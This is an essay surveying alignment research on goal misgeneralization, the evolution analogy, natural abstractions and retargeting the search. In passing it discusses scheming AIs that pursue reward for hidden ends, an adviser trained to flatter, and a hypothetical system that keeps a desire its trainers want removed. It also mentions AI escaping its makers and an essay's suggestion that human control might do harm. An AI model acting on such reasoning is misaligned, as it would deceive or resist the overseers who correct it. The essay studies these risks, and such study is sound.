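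Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that never stopped training. It was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. So a correct reward can eventually repair a wrong goal if the agent keeps receiving it and the damage is reversible. When the regrowth rate could fall to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

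### How rare the revealing cases can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training on a correct reward can still produce an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a rival goal require different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the rival goal perfectly loses at most one point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best score, it can produce an agent with the rival goal when α is no larger than ε. For example, if α is 0.1% and ε is 1%, training could stop with this agent because its score is close enough to the best.

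Ordinary training needed the revealing levels to make up about 10% of all levels in two maze tasks and about 1% in a third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

They also tested another method, in which a second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, meaning that its score falls furthest short of the best possible one. If the worst mixture of levels produces a regret of at most ε, then so does every other mixture, including whatever the agent meets after training. The method usually worked with fewer revealing levels than ordinary training needed. Its strongest form worked at every nonzero proportion of revealing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

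This pressure on goals is quite similar to the pressure on skills, since it comes from finding situations that expose the agent's mistakes, but people have to supply it. The strongest form of the method required the best possible score for each level in advance. Without those scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. The guarantee also assumes that trainers can produce such situations and reward the right behaviour in them. They could hardly do this for a situation in which a system had a real chance to escape their control.

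Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents' goals follow any pattern where the reward does not determine them. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with one target and some with two targets in succession. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, many of which it had never seen. In 89.73% of cases, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two the agent would choose more often, so the preferences were fairly consistent even though nothing in training required them to be.

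Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines chose colour over shape. The reward favoured neither feature, so the difference must come from other details of the agents and their training. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences well from its training history, so in these small mazes the preferences that the reward left open were far from random. If researchers could find similar regularities in larger systems, they could choose training that leads to the goals they want.

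### When the scores favour another goal

People training a system to give advice can't count on a reward as clear as collecting a coin. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Matthew Barnett agreed that counting arguments are weak evidence for scheming. He thought it more plausible that training, including the data, might reward scheming systems over honest ones.

Suppose the adviser's clients rate its answers. On 95 questions out of 100, they give the highest rating to the most helpful answer, and on the other five they prefer flattery. An adviser that aims to help gets the top rating 95 times, while one that aims to please and has learned when to flatter gets it all 100 times. Training now pushes the adviser away from the intended goal of helping.

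If the clients made mistakes at random on those five questions instead, neither goal would gain an advantage. Judging when flattery will work takes a good understanding of people, so the same flaw can make the adviser more capable and less aligned.

According to the Goodfire essay, this happens even in ordinary training situations. A system that really cared about people might be distracted by wondering whether its millionth calculus problem did any good, and so perform worse than a system with a stranger goal that concentrated better. It also wouldn't tell graders everything they wanted to hear. Trainers who expected aligned behaviour to look different would select against such a system without noticing. Reward-seeking, the goal of scoring highly for its own sake, is one goal that benefits from every such flaw in training.

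Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for calculus problems, and it may be tiny. The arithmetic of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also favours the intended goal here. If training accepts anything within 1% of the best score, and flattery raises the score on only one question in 200, training may leave a helpful adviser unchanged. Barnett adds that AI companies have strong incentives to look for such mistakes, though he doesn't expect them to find every one. The danger is greatest where graders often make the same mistake and the system can find it more easily than they can.

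### Which flaws a system would repair

Even with flawed scores, a system might be able to improve its goals after training, as the model did with its logarithms. The Goodfire essay gives a hypothetical example in which trainers try to teach a system to value niceness, using data that sometimes rewards flattery. The system learns to value seeming nice, and also to value making people psychologically dependent on it. Later it notices the second desire in its behaviour, but whether it removes that desire depends on what else it wants.

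Suppose the system counts one point for each person it helps and one for each person who comes to depend on it. If it keeps both desires, it expects to help 90 of its next 100 users and make 30 dependent, scoring 120 points. Without the desire for dependence, it expects to help 95 and make nobody dependent, scoring 95. Its trainers would prefer to remove that desire, but by the system's current values, removing it would lose 25 points. The system's predictions could all be accurate, so better knowledge wouldn't make it favor the change.

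Real systems may not simply add up their desires. A desire to be nice gives a system a reason to object to making people dependent, and people sometimes give up a prejudice because it conflicts with their sense of fairness. The Goodfire essay allows for this, but points out that the system might instead drop niceness, or merge the two desires into a new trait with a different aim. Nothing outside the system settles a conflict between niceness and a wish for dependence in the way the bridge settled the question about the logarithm. A system with mostly good goals might well fix the remaining flaws, but one with badly wrong goals could just as confidently remove the good parts.

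A system that wanted to value whatever its trainers intended would treat the desire for dependence as a mistake and try to remove it. But this wish is also a goal, so the trainers would first have to instil it, and strongly enough that it overrides the system's other goals.

Despite that answer, the reply has some merit, because one wish may be easier to instil than a complete set of human values. For a system with that wish, many questions about goals would also become questions of fact, such as what the trainers meant by "helpful", and evidence can correct mistakes about those. But evidence wouldn't correct a flaw in the wish itself. A system that wanted to value whatever its trainers would approve of might conclude that the easiest solution was to change what they approve of. Soares considers a similar proposal, that a wide range of starting points might lead a system to defer to its operators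 and avoid large side effects. He agrees that this is plausibly much easier than giving it full human values, but says that nobody has explained how to direct a system at deference so that it keeps deferring as its capabilities grow.

### What each training update teaches

Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, raised a more direct objection to premise 4 in conversation with Soares, who reports it from memory and warns that he may have summarized it poorly. In Soares's account, whenever trainers score a system's attempt by what they value, the resulting update contains some information about how to succeed and some about what to succeed at. If the trainers could measure what they value perfectly, they could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned.

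The condition about a perfect measure sets aside the problem of flawed scores. But the agents in the CoinRun experiment received correct rewards and still learned the wrong goal, because they never trained on a level where the coin was away from the end. Hebbar's objection is therefore strongest when training includes enough cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and the experiments mostly support it under that condition.

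Soares replies that the objection assumes all of a system's gains in ability come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, just as a huge part of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. A system that kept learning in this way would become more capable without further updates about its goals.

This reply doesn't fit the way AI models gained most of their skill in 2026. Brown and Young list the usual stages of training for leading models: predicting text, imitating good examples, learning from human feedback and learning from rewards that a program can check. Each stage updates the model's parameters. Byrnes observed in 2025 that what models pick up during a task mostly lasts only as long as the conversation. When a system such as Codex helps build its successor, the successor still gains its skill through training, and its trainers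 get another chance to shape its goals. The reply would fit much better if systems came to rely on large stores of their own notes, methods and discoveries that never passed through training.

However, current training also poses a problem for Hebbar's objection. An update contains information about the intended goal only if the score depends on that goal. A proof checker gives the same proof the same score whether the system that wrote it cares about people or only about scores, so training on mathematics can make a system much more skilled while teaching it almost nothing about which of these to care about. Developers add other stages to shape a model's values, but these need not grow in proportion to the training that builds skill. A gap like the one Soares predicts could therefore open during training itself.

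How serious that gap becomes depends partly on whether values learned in one stage of training survive the next. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained on a second target often still favoured features of the first, even when those features no longer earned reward. If large language models behave similarly, values from an early stage could last through a long period of training on mathematics and code, whether they are good or bad, and bad ones might be harder to replace. In the mazes, when the two targets shared a feature, the agents' existing attachment to it made them learn less about the second target's new features.

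## Human evolution as the one past case

The agents in Brown and Young's mazes were far from generally intelligent. Human evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence, and the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, gives this as the reason for bringing it up so often. The 2022 essays also rely on this case.

### What the analogy claims

An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, its success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. The analogy has four steps:

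1. Natural selection favoured traits that raised our ancestors' fitness.
2. It eventually produced brains capable of general reasoning, which people have used for things no ancestor did, such as landing on the Moon.
3. These brains didn't aim at fitness itself. They had desires for things like sweet food and sex, which tended to raise fitness in the conditions of the time.
4. Once people could change those conditions, they satisfied the same desires in ways that don't raise fitness, such as sex with contraception. Learning what fitness is didn't make them start pursuing it.

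In the comparison with AI, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, fitness to the training score, and ancestral Africa to the training situations. Proponents use the Moon landing to support premise 3 and contraception to support premise 4. Human evolution provides no evidence for or against premise 1, because one species can't show whether different learners converge.

Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, uses a thought experiment to argue that people don't aim at fitness. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of art and scenery with a module that serves your genes better through mechanical reasoning. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would not. A commenter adds that in the late 1980s evolutionary psychologists stopped treating animals as fitness maximizers. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced that idea with the view that animals have separate adaptations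 that track things like food, mates and kin.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the analogy in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases them as arguing that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from how it evolved or was trained. Someone who knew only the selection pressures on humans would have struggled to predict ice cream or sucralose.

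### Culture and discarded learning

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump in capability had a cause that AI development lacks. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update in that time. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans began passing on some of what they learned through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives each generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

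AI companies put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so they don't lose learning on this scale. Pope says that to repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to build a learner whose own training objective leaves out human values. The developer would then have to give it about a billion times as much optimization as the process that designed it and let it run unsupervised, an approach Pope compares to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps.

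Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that, on Pope's account, humans made their leap through these same mechanisms. Pope replies that neither mechanism would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. A commenter on Pope's essay doubts that the details of brains and genes matter so much, because human capabilities jumped a second time once enough modern humans lived together.

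If Pope is right, evolution is poor evidence that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. But the five premises don't require a sudden jump, and it hardly matters for premise 3 whether the abilities that got people to the Moon came from genes or from accumulated knowledge. Pope also argues that human skills became so broad because science kept widening what each generation could learn from, so a sudden gain in breadth would need new data. Mathematics is at least a partial exception to this.

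His point about goals is a stronger objection. The CoinRun agent trained on one set of levels and then acted in another. Every human brain starts learning afresh at birth, so people didn't train on the savanna and then move to the city. A forager and an office worker are the products of separate training runs of roughly the same system, and the office worker's training included ice cream. Their different behaviour therefore doesn't show what happens when a trained system enters a new environment.

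The innate rewards that make sugar pleasant and injury painful did stay the same across the two runs, though. They led to healthy eating in one environment and to tooth decay in another. The closest parallel in AI is a reward that developers designed for one setting and kept using in a different one. That is goal misspecification, whereas the essays of 2022 used human evolution mainly to warn about goals that training instils by accident.

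### Whether the outcome was a failure

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) counts copies of genes and puts humanity more than 10,000 times above a typical species of great ape. Cannell thinks this total is what matters, whether or not individuals think about fitness. He adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilizations that died out this way, and he knows of none. But this is weak evidence, since we also know of no other species that built a civilization and survived.

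The main reply in the comments is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large totals. One commenter imagines a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, though each copy slightly reduces everyone's number of offspring. The gene would spread through the whole species, even if the species then went extinct. By this relative standard people do badly, since many could raise far more children than they choose to have. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says that if people wanted fitness for its own sake, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

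Other commenters pointed out that selection is still at work. Groups that have more children make up more of the next generation, so whatever makes people want large families should spread if children inherit it. This corrects people's goals, but it takes many generations, and culture can change people's choices within one. The situation resembles retraining an AI system that changes its circumstances faster than its trainers can respond.

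Soares accepts that people care deeply about having children. He separately claims, while admitting that this is more controversial, that a future run by an AI that valued goodness only as much as people value fitness would not be particularly good. Most parents would still love their children if the children swapped their genomes for silicon. Love and fitness have mostly gone together because nobody has had that option. Cannell's tally covers only the options people have had so far, so it can't show whether love and fitness would still go together if people had many more.

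In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace (2024) takes natural selection in a very broad sense, as favouring whatever tends to exist. She thinks humanity has a decent chance of meeting that standard by spreading to other galaxies. That is a very narrow target, and people may hit it with urges that evolved for life 200,000 years ago. Critics answered that selection favours individuals who outcompete others in their group, even when the group suffers. One critic added that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so success at them is little evidence of what selection instilled in humans. An AI that escaped its makers and filled the galaxy would also meet Grace's standard.

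### Fitness as a measurement

Kaj Sotala rejects the first step of the analogy. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines breeding moths for a light colour. A single gene with a light and a dark version controls the colour, and of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies reproduce, three quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. If each parent contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light version's fitness is therefore 45 and the dark version's is 32.5.

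The breeder wanted light moths, but the two fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeding favoured them. The calculation would be the same if the selection had come from birds eating the moths. *Concepts of fitness and selection* likewise argues that, under each of four major definitions, fitness measures the intensity of selection.

The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to light ones. Sotala concludes that selection never had a constant target to build into human minds. It gave people a mixture of desires, including desires for sex, children and children's safety, and people still have them.

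Contraception was also not the first thing to break the link between sex and surviving children. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, because small children are a burden to people on the move but can soon be useful on a farm. Sotala therefore sees modern family sizes as the result of the same old desires in new circumstances. He thinks an AI that trainers consistently rewarded for acting on human values might keep to them even more reliably than people have kept to theirs.

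A commenter replied that the moths changed colour in both directions for the same reason: better-hidden moths survived. On this view, survival and reproduction are a better description of what selection tracks than any colour. The commenter also compared the changes in what selection favours to the training of AlphaGo, an AI that learned the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents earns rewards early in training but not once opponents learn to counter it, while the aim throughout is to win.

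In his answer, Sotala separated two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weaker version, that a desire can persist after its effects have changed, so training a system to pursue something in one context gives no particular reason to expect the intended result in a very different one. He rejects the stronger version, that evolution gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to end up almost unrecognizably far from what its trainers wanted. The commenter thought the weaker version was enough to support the case for misalignment, and it is also enough to support premise 5.

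The persistence of human desires is less reassuring about AI than Sotala suggests, because an AI's desires may last without ever having been the ones its developers intended. His comparison works best if rewarding an AI for acting on human values directly gives it those values, as selection for parental care seems to have made parents want to care for their children.

### A designer who goes away

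Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. He instead uses a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and innate drives to guide that learning. For example, pain discourages injury, and sweet food is rewarding, especially when someone is hungry. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, then leaves and returns in 2025.

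Some human behavior would have been very hard to foresee in detail, such as caring intensely about the position of Jupiter. People have also started altering what evolution gave them, with Ozempic for hunger and Adderall for attention. Others satisfy their evolved drives much more directly than before. Curiosity evolved to make people explore their surroundings, and they now explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house.

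In this version, Ev corresponds to the programmers, and learning within a lifetime corresponds to AI training. Pope's objection about separate training runs doesn't apply, because the story doesn't need a system that finishes training and then enters a new environment. Its learners never stop learning, and they create most of the changes themselves. Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised, and that programmers might be too. He doesn't say whether she would be pleased. If people replaced DNA with a synthetic molecule, she might not mind, or she might be horrified, depending on what she had originally wanted.

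The obvious reply is that developers can stay involved. Pope notes that natural selection never intervenes when a child is learning the wrong things, but developers can stop a training run, inspect the system and change its rewards. Byrnes calls this an important point. He expects less from tests before release, since he has watched people all his life and is still radically uncertain about what humanity will become. Supervision during use could help much more, because developers could respond to the first surprise instead of finding 100,000 years' worth of them. But supervision only works if people keep up with what the system discovers. An AI that runs a company has to keep working out things its supervisors haven't thought of, and Byrnes doubts that supervisors will stay involved at every step.

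### The missing concept

Evolution also couldn't give early humans fitness as an explicit goal, because they had no concept of it. Abstraction theory suggests why. A forager can recognize a child or a brother from many separate cues, so a brain can learn those concepts in a few years. Fitness shows up mainly in the statistics of many generations, which no forager could observe. Selection could therefore attach rewards to a taste or an injury, but not to the idea of fitness.

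Language models, by contrast, have already learned from a vast amount of human writing about what people value before anyone rewards them for good conduct. A commenter on Byrnes's essay lists personal stories with readers' reactions, judges' rulings and thousands of philosophy books, and contrasts them with the handful of crude drives that Ev supplied. Developers can therefore at least try to use training to attach a goal to the intended concept, whether or not that concept proves suitable. The human case can't show that this would fail, because it was never possible under natural selection.

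However, the missing concept doesn't fully explain the human case. Foragers understood what children were, but selection still didn't make having as many surviving children as possible their overriding aim. Perhaps a mixture of simpler desires worked better or was easier for genes to produce.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) offers a comparison closer to current training. He imagines technology frozen at its present level while selection acts on humans for a vastly longer time or, better still, acts directly on whole brains that already understand fitness. Some of the people who did well might value fitness for its own sake, and others might simply want as many children as possible. A third kind might have quite different long-term goals and pursue fitness only to gain the power to achieve them. All three could leave many descendants, so understanding fitness doesn't determine which kind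 selection would favour. That understanding also makes the third kind possible, because nobody can deliberately pursue fitness for an ulterior purpose without knowing what it is.

The order of events also matters. People learned about fitness long after their drives had formed, and learning about it did not make them want it. Language models usually learn about human values before developers train them to act well, which is more promising. But a system that keeps learning will also form concepts after that training, and understanding a new concept would not by itself make the system care about it.

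## Whether human values are a convergent abstraction

Language models learn about human values before anyone trains them to behave well, whereas foragers had no concept of genetic fitness. Wentworth and other abstraction researchers see an opportunity in this. If capable learners all arrive at the same concepts, and those include what people want, then developers could direct a system at a target it already understands, and premise 1 would help to overcome the problem described in premise 4. For this to work, the things people care about would have to be natural abstractions, and the concept of "what people value" would probably have to be one too. Developers would also need a way to make a system act on a concept it has.

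### Trees, windows and quantum fields

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth says he cares about things like windows and trees, and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. Someone trying to identify human values can therefore ignore nearly all the goals that could be written in the language of fundamental physics. With a good theory of abstraction, they could identify the few that remain.

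Wentworth illustrates the size of this gain with a baby learning the word "apple". There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and a rule for "apple" must classify each one as an apple or not. If all rules were equally likely, the baby would need to see every image labelled before it knew the rule. Real babies need one or two examples, so they must already favour certain ways of grouping things. If natural abstractions explain why, a machine that favours the same groupings might need few examples to learn which things people care about.

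The coarse agreement between vision and language models supports convergence for ordinary objects. Convergence probably comes in degrees, as a commenter on one of Wentworth's essays suggests. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but they never think of it when they look at someone. The commenter thinks that which concepts come naturally depends partly on the learner, because brains and many networks expect patterns to recur and to stay in one place.

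Some of the things people value most are harder cases. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) suggests that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans but less natural for AI systems, because they depend on how a mind is built. An AI that predicts people would still need some concept of humour, much as a zoologist needs a concept of echolocation. But a concept learned by observing people might work only for familiar jokes.

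Knowing what people care about also doesn't settle how much they care about each thing. The AI adviser in the earlier example had the right three facts about its clients, but there were still 40,320 ways to rank the outcomes.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth considers the concept of human values itself in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did because of their values, but no identifiable part of it would represent those values. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often represent trees simply, for example with one neuron or one direction in their activations. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, which a network with limited capacity needs and a full simulation doesn't.

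He argues that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. Trees are messy products of evolution too, so the messiness of human values doesn't rule this out. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

He was confident that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about the values themselves, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. He considered this distinction important, but almost everyone he talked to about the essay missed it. In a later discussion, he explained that his 70% estimate covered the inputs together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he raised it to at least 85%. The estimate is therefore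 mainly about the things people care about, and gives little support to the idea that "human values" is a natural concept.

A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the approach can help even if values aren't a natural abstraction, as long as they are easier to describe with the concepts a system already has than with raw data. Suppose, for example, that picking out human values takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices in terms of pixels and letters, but only 30 in terms of people, promises and injuries. If each labelled example settles one choice, the trainers need about 30 examples instead of 1,000. The reviewer adds that trainers will always need some data about what people want, and a correct account of how that data relates to people's values.

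### A window in the data

Any such data is at best a proxy for human values. Ratings, for example, record what raters approved of, which isn't always what was good for them. Wentworth describes how training might still succeed. If the ratings are too noisy for the system to learn exactly how people produced them, and it already has a simple concept of human values, using that concept may be the easiest way to predict the ratings. The data must be good enough to lead the system to the concept but too poor to reveal the rating process. Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meets both conditions.

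The adviser's ratings illustrate how a window might arise. As before, clients prefer flattery on five questions out of 100 and the most helpful answer on the rest. Suppose that careless clicking also reverses 45% of the ratings at random. Before seeing any ratings, the system assigns 100 times more probability to their being meaningless than to their tracking helpfulness. It also assigns 100 times more probability to their tracking helpfulness than to their tracking whatever pleases clients, because helpfulness is the simpler concept for it. On average, helpfulness becomes the best explanation after about 1,150 ratings and remains so until about 4,600, when pleasing clients becomes the better one. If clients reversed only 1% of the ratings, the window would run from about 11 ratings to about 20.

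Gradient descent doesn't involve such a neat comparison of explanations. But the example suggests that noise can increase the number of ratings before a system stops favoring helpfulness, though not indefinitely, and a developer who collected a million ratings would be far past that point. A system that already had a simple concept of the rating process would also be less likely to favor helpfulness in the first place.

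Wentworth gave this path a 10% to 20% chance of working if the system has a simple representation of human values, and about 10% overall. He roughly halved the overall estimate for alignment that lasts as AI systems build their successors. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, which would also select for systems that only seem to. Wentworth therefore argued that alignment could happen without special effort but estimated that it probably won't, which is consistent with premise 5.

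### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) examines what it would mean for a system to learn someone's values. In the standard formula for rational choice, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(o | a) · U(o) over outcomes *o*. For a person, those outcomes consist mostly of latent variables, which people infer from what they see and hear, such as whether a stranger is happy. These variables belong to the person's own model of the world. An AI with a different model has different variables, so someone has to work out which of them, if any, correspond to the person's.

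Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In some worlds, a genocide is happening in an obscure country. Most of the pictures don't reveal it, so he ranks those worlds as highly as peaceful ones. He gives a low rank only to the few where mass graves appear in the news. The AI may conclude that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

The obvious remedy, aiming at what is really happening instead of at her impression of it, doesn't work if she also cares about the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for the AI to make happy.

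Asking people to rank the AI's actions doesn't avoid the problem. They can't foresee most of the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their picture of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because someone may care about people whose lives they will never affect, and their choices won't show how much. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx describes a broader version of this, the value generalization problem, in which an AI sees only a limited sample of what people value and has to predict the rest.

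An AI that uses the human's world model will make the human's mistakes, but the things the human values may not be defined in the AI's own model.

An agent with a very different world model could still share some human concepts if those concepts correspond to natural latents. An alien, for example, could notice that examining one tree teaches it about others, and so find what the human word "tree" refers to. The translation theorem supports this, but it assumes that both agents make the same predictions. That assumption is least likely to hold when an AI understands something much better than people do, which is when people will most need translation.

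### Several things called human values

Five years later, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argued that people use "human values" and "goodness" interchangeably even though they are different things. A person's values are roughly what they long for when they imagine it. Goodness, as people ordinarily use the word, consists of the messages they spread about what others should value. The two overlap a great deal in love, for example, but a gay man whose society condemns homosexuality will usually still be attracted to men and may also feel ashamed.

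Commenters questioned the division. One gave the example of a 12-year-old girl who longs to wear a certain style only because older teenagers made it look cool. Wentworth accepted that a message becomes part of someone's values once it produces the longing by itself. Another commenter values helping sick friends but finds the idea of delivering groceries to them mostly annoying. A third asked about a sadist who has learned that torturing animals is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist would still have practical reasons not to do it, such as keeping friends, but he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it.

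The third commenter thinks that people's real values differ from both their longings and the norms around them, and that finding out what those values are will take much more philosophy. So there are at least three candidates for the concept an AI should learn, and some are easier to learn than others. Human writing is full of praise and blame, so a language model should readily learn what people call good.

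A commenter on *Alignment By Default* had made a similar point about the phrase "human values". A model trained on human language will learn how people use the phrase, whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. But that usage is full of contradictions, and an AI that maximized "human values" in the sense used in the average YouTube video might produce mostly displays of virtue. According to the commenter, the values an ideal philosopher would reach after very long reflection would be a better target, but the commenter wouldn't recognize them even after seeing ten examples.

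### Agreement that strong optimization could break

Claude Opus 3, a model made by Anthropic, has led some people to believe that training can find a general concept of goodness. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, considers what would follow. If the concept is natural in the strong sense, a capable enough learner should reach something close to it from human data, and it would be safer to hand decisions over to AI systems. Continued human control could even do harm by pulling those systems away from goodness towards narrower goals. But if the concept depends on particular data and training, AI and human ideas of goodness could agree in a huge range of situations and still diverge when a system optimizes hard for its own version, as the classifiers' idea of an apple did on altered photographs. The essay does not settle which is true.

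Agreement with people in ordinary cases is limited evidence that a system has learned their concept of goodness. Suppose a system scores plans as people would, except that one plan in a million is terrible and gets the highest score of all. If the system chooses among 100 plans, the chance that a terrible one is among them is about 1 in 10,000, so months of testing might not reveal the flaw. If it uses the same concept to choose among ten million plans, the chance that it will pick a terrible one is above 99.99%.

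In the comments, one reader argued that human moral instincts evolved because people are intelligent social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. In this reader's view, human cultures converge on similar ideas of goodness, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not share them. Another reader objected that instincts and concepts are separate. People have concepts of both egoism and altruism, though they are neither completely selfish nor selfless. An AI could likewise learn the human concept of goodness without sharing the instincts behind it.

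Even if human values are not a convergent abstraction in general, systems trained on human data may still learn them. Aliens might never think of kosher meat on their own, but they would learn the concept if they studied Jewish law. Language models learn about human morality in the same sense, and Millidge's case for optimism relies partly on how much they learn about values from text. One commenter guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction in general but thinks it might be one for anybody trying to predict humans.

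But prediction only requires a model to match the judgments people actually make. People have written very little about situations that only a powerful AI could create, so the data does little to constrain the concept there. Learning from human text is therefore a good reason to expect agreement in familiar cases, but a much weaker reason to expect it under the large shifts that the argument is about.

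A system that predicts people also needs concepts for outcomes that nobody wants. The reviewer of *Alignment By Default* asks whether "Molochian" values might be a natural abstraction too. "Molochian" describes what competition drives groups to do against their members' wishes, as when every firm in an industry works longer hours because its rivals do. These pressures explain a lot of human behaviour, and a system could mistake them for human values.

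### Retargeting the search

Even a perfect concept of human values would be part of a system's world model, and so, by the definitions used here, a capability. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes a direct way to turn it into a goal, which he calls retargeting the search. It requires very good interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the activity inside a network represents. It also requires the system to plan with a general search process that can accept different targets, as a satellite navigator can find a route to any address. Developers would then do the following:

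1. Find the process that searches for plans.
2. Find where that process stores its current target.
3. Find the system's own concept of what the developers want, such as what the user intends.
4. Replace the stored target with that concept.

If this worked, it would bypass premise 4, because developers would no longer rely on training to select the right goal. They would still have to choose the target well, and Wentworth thinks the method is too fragile for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He expects that developers would have to build the target from the system's concepts rather than find it ready-made, and he guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in those concepts than "human values". Developers would probably also have to repeat the replacement throughout training so that the system never acted on a bad goal.

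The main objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is that much of the work of planning is coming up with plans. A system that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Even if it compares a million, its success depends mostly on which million it generates, and it may have learned to generate plans that suit its original goal rather than a new one. The chess program Stockfish, for example, speeds up its search with specialized rules for judging whether a position is winning. If someone changed its target to having as many pawns as possible, those rules would be little help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

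Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, a planner can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide, wherever the exit is. Natural abstractions may work the same way. In the earlier ship example, dividing the problem by shaft speed would help an engineer who wanted the quietest combination as much as one who wanted the cheapest. Wentworth also points out that planners break problems into smaller ones, so they must constantly accept new targets. He mentions a colleague whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Redirecting a planner would require changing only its outermost target, and it could go on setting its own subgoals.

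The commenter who raised the objection accepted that a system could be built this way, but expected most systems to be more closely tuned to their training. Another commenter thought that retargeted systems would lose to rivals whose shortcuts suited their goals. Someone else answered that retargeted systems might not need to be as good if developers could retarget all the systems that mattered.

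The CoinRun agent shows how the second step could fail. Its actor and critic had learned different wrong goals, so there was no single stored target to replace. But that agent had only one task, whereas Premise 3 concerns systems that can use their skills for many goals. Such systems are the most likely to have a planner that accepts many targets, so the objection is weaker for them than for Stockfish. Even so, a general planner could be spread through a network in a way that nobody knew how to edit.

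At the end of 2025, retargeting the search was still the last step in *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly account of his research. He wrote that researchers can learn a lot from natural latents about which information a system needs to pass around, but much less about how to represent it. He thought they understood even less about how a network comes to store the structure of its surroundings. Without that knowledge, developers can't reliably find the concept they want to use as the target.

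### Diamonds

Soares credits Wentworth with attacking the real problem but doubts that Wentworth's theory will make an alien mind's concepts understandable. In his essay on research plans, he compares the difficulty to scanning the brains of evolving animals. The scans might decode vision very well but be of little use once the animals invented language and abstract mathematics.

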